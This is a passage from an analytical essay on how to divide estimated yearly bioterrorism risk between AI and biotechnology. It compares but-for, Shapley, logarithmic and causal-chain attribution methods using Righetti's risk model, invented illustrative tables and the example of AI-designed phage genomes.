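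Walsh calls the scenarios notional and points out that writing a plan is different from carrying it out. The multiplication also makes small differences look large. A 28 percent improvement at each of the five steps multiplies the final probability by 3.4. Walsh reports that OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

The paired versions must differ only in AI, or the difference in risk between them would not be due to AI. In one of Walsh's examples, the attacker orders DNA from the same company in both versions. AI's contribution is then the but-for difference it makes in a world that already has biotechnology. Righetti likewise subtracts his baseline from his scenario to get what he calls the implied marginal risk, which is 0.90 percentage points, or 86 percent of the 1.05. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the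 same procedure for other dangers, estimating every parameter first without language models and then with them.

Righetti's model includes biotechnology only through its effects on other quantities. The price of equipment affects how many people could afford an attempt, and better tools make the laboratory work easier. He mentions that advances in synthetic biology and automation could change the difficulty independently of AI. One of his reviewers wrote that cheaper DNA and equipment would also raise the risk substantially. But none of the scenarios changes biotechnology while holding AI fixed, so the model gives no but-for share for biotechnology to compare with AI's 86 percent.

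In a second scenario, "AI systems (or other technology)" also help attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly risk is then 1.3 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 52,000 a year. The but-for share, which belongs to AI and the other technology jointly, is 88 percent of the risk and 96 percent of the expected deaths.

### Four methods applied to the same table

To divide the 1.05 percent, suppose that the yearly risk would be 0.01 percent with neither AI nor modern biotechnology, and 0.07 percent with AI alone. Both numbers are invented, and Righetti has not endorsed them. His two estimates fill the bottom row:

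| Yearly risk | Without better AI | With better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without biotechnology | 0.01% (invented) | 0.07% (invented) |
| With biotechnology | 0.15% | 1.05% |

In this table AI multiplies the risk by seven with or without biotechnology, and biotechnology multiplies it by 15 with or without AI. The interaction term is 1.05 − 0.07 − 0.15 + 0.01, or 0.84 percentage points, which is 80 percent of the whole risk. The shares therefore depend mostly on what each method does with the interaction:

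| Method | AI | Biotechnology | Left over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for difference | 86% | 93% | | 179% |
| Added-first contribution | 6% | 13% | | 19% |
| Shapley value | 46% | 53% | 1% | 100% |
| Division on a logarithmic scale | 42% | 58% | | 100% |

AI's but-for difference is 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.90 percentage points, and its added-first contribution is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.48 points. The same calculations for biotechnology give 0.98, 0.14 and 0.56 points. Together, the two Shapley values account for all of the risk except the 0.01 percent that would exist with neither cause.

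Biotechnology gets a larger share of the risk than AI under every method, but only because of the invented values in the table. If the risk with AI alone were 0.30 percent instead of 0.07 percent, AI would get the larger share under every method.

### Dividing the doublings

The last method uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The risk with both causes is 0.01 × 7 × 15 percent, so the two causes together multiply the original risk by 105, and

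log 105 = log 7 + log 15.

Dividing log 7 by log 105 gives AI a 42 percent share and leaves 58 percent for biotechnology. There is no interaction term on a log scale, so the order in which the causes arrive doesn't affect their shares. The risk doubles 6.7 times as it rises from 0.01 to 1.05 percent, with AI accounting for 2.8 of those doublings and biotechnology for 3.9.

But a share of the doublings is not a share of the risk. The first doubling adds 0.01 percentage points, and the last one, from 0.525 to 1.05 percent, adds more than 50 times as much. Somebody who heard that 42 percent of the risk was due to AI might expect 58 percent of it, or about 0.6 percent a year, to remain without AI. In the table only 0.15 percent remains. (The Shapley value would mislead the same person in much the same way.)

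The logarithmic method has a clear advantage over the Shapley value because AI's share doesn't depend on how the other causes are divided. If the factor of 15 were split into a factor of 3 for gene synthesis and a factor of 5 for laboratory equipment, AI would still have 2.8 of the 6.7 doublings.

Very small numbers can dominate the result of the logarithmic method, which is its weakness. If the two invented cells are ten times smaller, at 0.001 and 0.007 percent, AI's Shapley share falls only from 46 to 43 percent, but its logarithmic share falls from 42 to 28 percent because biotechnology now multiplies the risk by 150. Nobody could tell a yearly risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.001 percent by observation. If biotechnology is strictly necessary, both cells are zero, and the method gives no answer because zero has no logarithm.

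The division is also less neat in Righetti's full model than in the four-cell table, because he adds three products, one for each group of people. Two of the changes he attributes to AI are greater ability and more attempts. With his central estimates, greater ability alone multiplies the total risk by 4.2, and more attempts alone multiply it by 1.26. If the total were a single product, the two together would multiply it by 5.3. They multiply it by 7 because attempts increase only in the groups whose ability rises most, so some interaction remains even on the logarithmic scale.

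On the ordinary scale, interactions inside the model are much larger. When Righetti raised only the graduates' ability, to about 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of attempts, to one per million, kept expected deaths below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. Since the baseline is 2,000, at least 59,000 of those deaths depend on the two changes happening together. He warns that leaving out such effects could lead to a large underestimate of the total risk.

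### If nobody could do it without biotechnology

The invented cells include a small risk from lone attackers who have no modern biotechnology. But the laboratory work in Righetti's model is arguably biotechnology, in which case both cells in the top row should be zero. AI's but-for share would still be 86 percent, and biotechnology's would rise to 100 percent. AI's Shapley value would be half of 0.90, or 0.45 points, which is 43 percent of the risk. Biotechnology would account for the other 57 percent.

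AI's share depends more on how one lists the causes than on this small change. Counting gene synthesis, published methods and equipment as three necessary causes leaves AI with a quarter of the 0.90 points, or 0.225, and lowers its share to 21 percent.

An analyst could equally well divide AI and leave biotechnology whole. If the rise from 0.15 to 1.05 percent needed both a chatbot for laboratory advice and a separate AI system for planning, each would get a third of the 0.90-point increase, and together they would have 57 percent of the risk. So with the same two estimates from Righetti and the assumption that biotechnology is necessary, AI's Shapley share can be 21, 43 or 57 percent, depending on how the causes are divided.

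### Which AI to leave out

Righetti's baseline also includes some AI. His instructions to reviewers describe it as "absent AI progress", but in the study that defines his scenario, the comparison group can use AI roughly as good as the best models of 2023. If those models had already raised the risk by half, the risk without AI would be 0.10 percent, and AI's but-for share of the 1.05 percent risk would be 90 percent instead of 86.

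Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, would call his baseline "pre-AI", a term they use even for a baseline that includes the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen find that developers' safety policies use the two kinds inconsistently. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible baselines, including human performance and a developer's own previous model.

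The choice of baseline matters little if it is earlier than 2023, but a lot if it is later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that last year's AI had already raised the risk from 0.15 to 0.75 percent, and that this year's raised it to 1.05 percent. Without biotechnology, the risk with last year's AI would be 0.05 percent. These figures keep the same factors of seven and 15.

| AI's share of the 1.05 percent | Compared with the original baseline | Compared with last year's AI |
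|---|---|---|
| But-for difference | 86% | 29% |
| Added-first contribution | 6% | 2% |
| Shapley value | 46% | 15% |
| Division on a logarithmic scale | 42% | 11% |

Under the Shapley value, biotechnology's share rises from 53 to 80 percent when the baseline moves to include last year's AI, though biotechnology itself has not changed. The method then assigns biotechnology most of the risk that last year's AI and biotechnology produce together.

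Small increases in risk over last year's AI can add up over a series of releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk from AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also asks whether a company's baseline should include the systems it expects its competitors to release. If the baseline includes them, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

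A baseline with a fixed date doesn't rise over time, but it can mix the effects of AI with those of biotechnology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, which would include both the AI and the biotechnology of that year. Suppose cheaper equipment had doubled the risk since then, so that the risk with 2021 tools was 0.075 percent. Measured from that baseline, the but-for share is 93 percent instead of 86. The additional seven points depend on better biotechnology, so an analyst who credited all 93 percent to AI would overstate its share. The simplest remedy is to give AI and biotechnology separate baseline dates.

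### Uncertainty about the risk and about the share

The top of Righetti's 90 percent range is 70 times the bottom for the baseline and 85 times the bottom for the scenario with better AI. AI's but-for share is much less uncertain than either risk, because many of the uncertain inputs change both risks by the same factor. If the chance that an attack starts an epidemic were 40 percent instead of 20, both risks would double and the share would still be 86 percent. The low ends of the two ranges, 0.02 and 0.15 percent, give a share of 87 percent, and the high ends give 89 percent.

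Those comparisons are only suggestive, since Righetti doesn't publish a range for the share. Some inputs do change the share. He says much of his uncertainty comes from not knowing how many PhD biologists would attempt an attack. AI helps them least, so its share shrinks as they make up more of the attackers. AI's but-for share would fall to 62 percent if their rate of attempts were ten times his estimate, and rise to 94 percent if it were a tenth. Some of his reviewers declined to assume that better AI would lead more people to try. Without that assumption, the share is 76 percent. Based on the reviewers' median risk estimates, it is 83 percent, or 67 percent for the experts alone.

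Plausible changes to the model move the but-for share between about 60 and 95 percent, while a change of method can move AI's share from 86 percent to 6. The choice of method therefore affects AI's share more than the uncertain inputs do. The inputs matter more for the size of the risk, because every method starts from the same estimate of 1.05 percent, and the true figure could be many times smaller or larger. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should probably worry more about the uncertain size of the risk than about how to divide it.

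AI's share can also depend on which outcome is measured. In Righetti's estimates, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so it accounts for 86 percent of them, the same as its share of the risk. The experts' median estimates of expected deaths were 5,000 without AI and 7,000 with it, which would give AI only 29 percent. Part of that difference may come from taking the medians separately.

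### Asking forecasters for the missing cells

Nobody has published estimates for the two cells in the top row of the table, which give the risk without biotechnology, with and without AI. Their precise values matter only for the logarithmic method. If neither is above 0.15 percent and AI does not reduce the risk, AI's Shapley share is between 43 and 50 percent, and biotechnology's but-for share is at least 86 percent.

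It would be more useful to ask about smaller changes in biotechnology that might happen. A survey could use two levels of AI, such as the best models of 2023 and the ones Righetti describes, and two levels of biotechnology, such as DNA sales with and without compulsory checks on customers. Each forecaster would estimate the risk for all four combinations. The estimates would show how much risk the checks prevent at each level of AI, and whether safeguards on AI and on DNA sales prevent some of the same risk.

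The organisers should ask forecasters to suppose that a law imposes the checks and everything else stays the same. Otherwise forecasters may change their estimates because they take the checks as a sign that governments have become more worried. The organisers should also calculate each forecaster's shares before taking a median.

Righetti's survey is a good starting point. His reviewers entered a low and a high value for each quantity in an online version of the model, saw the result, and then gave an overall estimate that could differ from it. He told them to allow two to four hours for the baseline but only about half an hour for both AI scenarios, because they were adjusting their earlier figures. Two more cells might take another half hour. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400, so the extra cost would be modest.

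Tired or careless answers would be a risk. One reviewer complained of losing track of their own opinion while working through the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tested one of its reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities sent to him, along with the reasons given for them. A survey on AI and biotechnology could include a similar check.

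The instruction to keep biotechnology fixed while AI improves might be the hardest to follow, because biologists use AI to develop new biotechnology. A forecaster would have to imagine much better AI that had somehow left biologists' tools unchanged.

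## AI-designed virus genomes: when one cause helps to produce the other

The methods applied so far treat AI and biotechnology as two separate switches, although each now helps to produce the other.

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported the first complete, working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people. *Generative design of novel bacteriophage genomes with genome language models* describes the models they used, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. *Science* published the work in August 2026. The team built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed *E. coli* bacteria, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

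The project needed biotechnology both to train the models and to make and test their designs. The models had learned from the genomes of more than two million phages, as Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports, and those data exist because biologists spent decades sequencing DNA. About 6 percent of the designs worked. Hie says in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that DNA synthesis is still expensive, so the team built only the most promising candidates. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, thinks that computing is now less of an obstacle to phage medicines than making and screening the designs. A phage that works is itself biotechnology, and other laboratories can grow it without using AI.

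People disagree about how much of the result is due to the AI. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that the model had more or less memorised a known phage, like a language model trained on many copies of one poem that then produces a variation on it. But an unoriginal design can still make a difference. The but-for question is whether the researchers could have got equally useful phages without the model. CAS reports that a mixture of the designed phages cleared bacteria that had become resistant to the natural template, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. This suggests that the AI added something, although other laboratory methods might have worked as well.

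The researchers kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised this precaution but doubted that everyone would be so careful. According to Xinhua, Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which the AI executives had also asked for in June.

### Removing AI, or removing AI and everything it made

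Suppose that AI raises biological risk in two ways. It advises attackers, and it has helped companies to make laboratory work cheaper, which benefits attackers whether or not they use AI themselves. Without AI, laboratory work would have stayed expensive. The numbers are invented:

| Yearly risk | Without AI's advice | With AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive laboratory work | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Cheaper laboratory work | 0.3% | 0.9% |

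The actual risk is 0.9 percent. If AI had never existed, attackers would have had neither the advice nor the cheaper laboratories, and the risk would have been 0.2 percent. AI's total effect is therefore 0.7 percentage points, or 78 percent of the risk. But if a government switched off every AI model tomorrow, the cheaper laboratories would remain, and the risk would fall only to 0.3 percent, a drop of 0.6 percentage points, or 67 percent.

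Once AI has changed the laboratories, anyone calculating a but-for difference has to decide whether to leave those changes in place. A government considering whether to withdraw models people already use would need the 67 percent, which leaves them in place. A historian studying what difference AI has made would need the 78 percent, which is the total effect. A government deciding whether to permit a new generation of models would also need a total effect, because those models haven't changed the laboratories yet.

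The total effect should include only changes that would not have happened without AI. According to Halstead in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the price of gene synthesis fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. Genome language models can't have contributed to that drop.

A regulator of laboratories would want a third figure, the risk if laboratory work became expensive again while attackers kept AI's advice. That risk would be 0.4 percent. Disabling the advice removes 0.6 points and disabling the cheaper laboratories removes 0.5, which add up to 1.1, although AI's total effect is only 0.7. In *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions*, O'Connell and Ferguson (2022) define fractions of this kind for the routes by which a risk factor causes disease, such as physical inactivity causing strokes through high blood pressure. They expect the fractions to overlap,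 and use them to compare the routes rather than to divide the total.

Some analysts want direct and indirect effects that add up to the total effect, so they have to decide which of the two includes the interaction term, which is 0.4 points here. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes both choices. With cheap laboratories, the direct effect of AI's advice is 0.6 points, which leaves 0.1 for the indirect effect. With expensive laboratories, the direct effect is 0.2 points, which leaves 0.5.

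Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the second kind for the natural direct effect. In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A manufacturer planning to eliminate the headaches would want to know how well the drug works when patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The corresponding effect for AI is the 0.2 points that its advice would add to the risk if AI had never made laboratory work cheaper. This is a third of the reduction in risk that a government would achieve by switching the models off now.

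The 0.4 points are what Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) call mediated interaction in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. The first cause produces the second and then works together with it. In their clearest example, all clownfish are born male and one male in each group turns into a female, so males are needed both to supply the female and to fertilise her eggs. Similarly, an attack might require both AI's advice and a laboratory technique that nobody could have developed without AI. Taking away either would prevent the attack, so the advice and the technique would each account for 100 percent of AI's effect.

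### Dividing the risk along a chain

*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides cases of a disease among causes in the order in which the causes act. The first cause gets credit for its total effect, including any effect it has through later causes. The second gets credit only to the extent that it did not result from the first. In one such chain, smoking in pregnancy makes low birthweight more common, and both raise a child's risk of mild intellectual disability.

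In one of Mason and Tu's invented datasets, the first factor makes the second 1.2 times as common. The first factor's attributable fraction is 26.67 percent. They then recalculate the table as if the first factor had no influence on the second, which gives the second factor an attributable fraction of 18.33 percent. The two fractions add up to 45 percent, the fraction for both factors together, because the factors don't interact in this dataset.

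AI and biotechnology do interact, so their shares of the risk need not add up to 100 percent. We assume that the risk would be zero without modern biotechnology. If we count AI first, it gets its total effect of 0.7 percentage points, or 78 percent of the risk. We then calculate biotechnology's share in a world where AI gives advice but has not made laboratories cheaper. The risk there is 0.4 percent, and removing biotechnology would eliminate all of it, so biotechnology gets 0.4 percentage points, or 44 percent of the original risk. The two shares add up to 122 percent.

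Mason and Tu include a third term for interaction, which here has to be −22 percent. It corrects for double counting. When attackers combine AI's advice with laboratories that AI did nothing to improve, they add 0.2 points to the risk, and the method credits those points to both causes. (In Mason and Tu's own examples the third term is positive, because two factors together do less harm than their separate effects would predict.)

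It also isn't obvious that AI should come first. Biologists were sequencing genomes long before anyone trained a model on them. If biotechnology comes first, its total effect is the entire 0.9 points. Splitting biotechnology by date, with sequencing before AI and cheaper laboratories after it, would give a more accurate causal chain. But the oldest link would get credit for everything that depended on it. Mason and Tu acknowledge that the shares depend on the assumed order and that the model behind it may be wrong.

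In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) modify the Shapley value by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They tested the method on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any factor when it had to come before marital status, occupation and working hours, all of which it helps to predict.

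Here are several ways to divide AI's total effect of 0.7 points between AI itself and the cheaper laboratory work:

| Method | AI | Cheaper laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate switches, added in both orders (ordinary Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| AI added first, bringing cheaper laboratories with it | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cheaper laboratories added first | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average of the previous two rows | 0.65 | 0.05 |
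| AI and cheaper laboratories removed, in both orders | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In the first row, adding AI means adding only its advice. In the second, adding AI also brings in the cheaper laboratories, so the risk rises from 0.2 to 0.9 percent and adding the laboratories afterwards doesn't change it. Frye and colleagues would use this order to favour root causes, and it gives AI its total effect. They also allow the reverse order for people who prefer to credit immediate causes.

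Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, see no need to restrict the orders. They let each cause have its natural consequences when it is added and average over every order, as in the fourth row. Cheaper laboratories add 0.1 points without AI's advice, and this method splits that amount equally between AI and the laboratories.

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects rentals. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. A method that ignores the link between season and temperature attributes both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Restricted orders put most of the weight on the season, and their own method gives some weight to each. They suggest that restricted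 orders may suit events with a clear order in time, since some psychologists have found that people tend to blame the root cause.

Researchers still disagree about this. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) follows the causal order and criticises ordinary Shapley values for including orders that could never occur. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) instead requires the direct cause to rank above the indirect one, which would place the laboratories above AI.

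Shares computed from restricted orders are also sensitive to the analyst's assumptions. Suppose again that AI and biotechnology are jointly necessary, so that the ordinary Shapley value gives each of them half. If AI must come first, its share is the probability that it leads to the biotechnology. AI gets everything if it is certain to lead to the biotechnology. If it has no influence on the biotechnology, adding AI changes nothing, and biotechnology gets everything. Heskes and colleagues report the same kind of jump in an example where two factors have equal shares until the analyst declares that one precedes the other. One factor then gets everything and the other gets nothing, even though the earlier factor has no effect on the later one.

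The last row of the table is the average attributable fraction, which equals the Shapley value when the causes can be switched off separately, but not when one produces the other. Removing AI first also removes the cheaper laboratories, so AI accounts for all 0.7 points. Ferguson and colleagues count consequences this way in their work on stroke, where removing a poor diet also lowers people's blood pressure. Removing the cheaper laboratories first takes away 0.5 points and leaves 0.2 for AI. Averaging the two orders gives AI 64 percent of the 0.7 points, compared with 93 percent when the causes are added instead of removed.

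### When AI also prevents epidemics

Pearl describes a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, and the pill prevents pregnancies. The pill could therefore cause many clots without increasing the number of women who get them.

AI may likewise prevent some epidemics and help to cause others. Hie argues that tools like his give people an advantage against natural pandemics and better defences against man-made threats. Halstead writes that AI tools already contribute to vaccine development. Natural pandemics aren't part of biological risk, but a system for detecting them early or a method for making vaccines quickly could also stop a man-made outbreak.

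Suppose that without AI there would be a 0.4 percent chance each year that people start an outbreak, and that every such outbreak would become a large epidemic. AI enables further attacks, which raise the chance of an outbreak to 1 percent. It also speeds up detection and vaccines, which stop 60 percent of outbreaks before they grow large. These numbers are invented too:

| Yearly chance, in percentage points | Outbreak starts | Stopped early | Becomes a large epidemic |
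|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks possible without AI | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Attacks that need AI | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The risk of a large epidemic is 0.4 percent with or without AI, so AI's net share is zero. Its gross share is 60 percent, because that fraction of the epidemics that still occur come from attacks that need AI. If detection and vaccines stopped 70 percent of outbreaks, the risk would fall to 0.3 percent and AI's net share would be −33 percent, but its gross share would still be 60 percent. Both figures are needed to account for the attacks that need AI and the epidemics that AI prevented.

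Each gross figure depends on whether the other effect is present. AI's help to attackers adds 0.60 points of risk if nobody has the new detection and vaccines, but only 0.24 points if everybody does. The protection prevents 0.24 points if attackers have no AI, and 0.60 if they have it. The net effect is zero whichever comes first, as long as both figures assume the same order. An analyst who took the two figures from different orders could conclude that AI had added or removed 0.36 points.

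The vaccines and detection systems that AI helped to create could also keep working after a government withdrew all AI models, in which case the risk would fall from 0.40 to 0.16 percent. AI's share of the risk would then be 60 percent if we calculated it by removing AI but keeping its products, and zero if we calculated it by removing both. With the cheaper laboratories, keeping AI's products gave the smaller share, because those products helped attackers. If the detection systems needed AI to run, a complete ban would shut them down too and might not reduce the risk at all, whereas safeguards that denied AI only to attackers could still reduce it to 0.16 percent.
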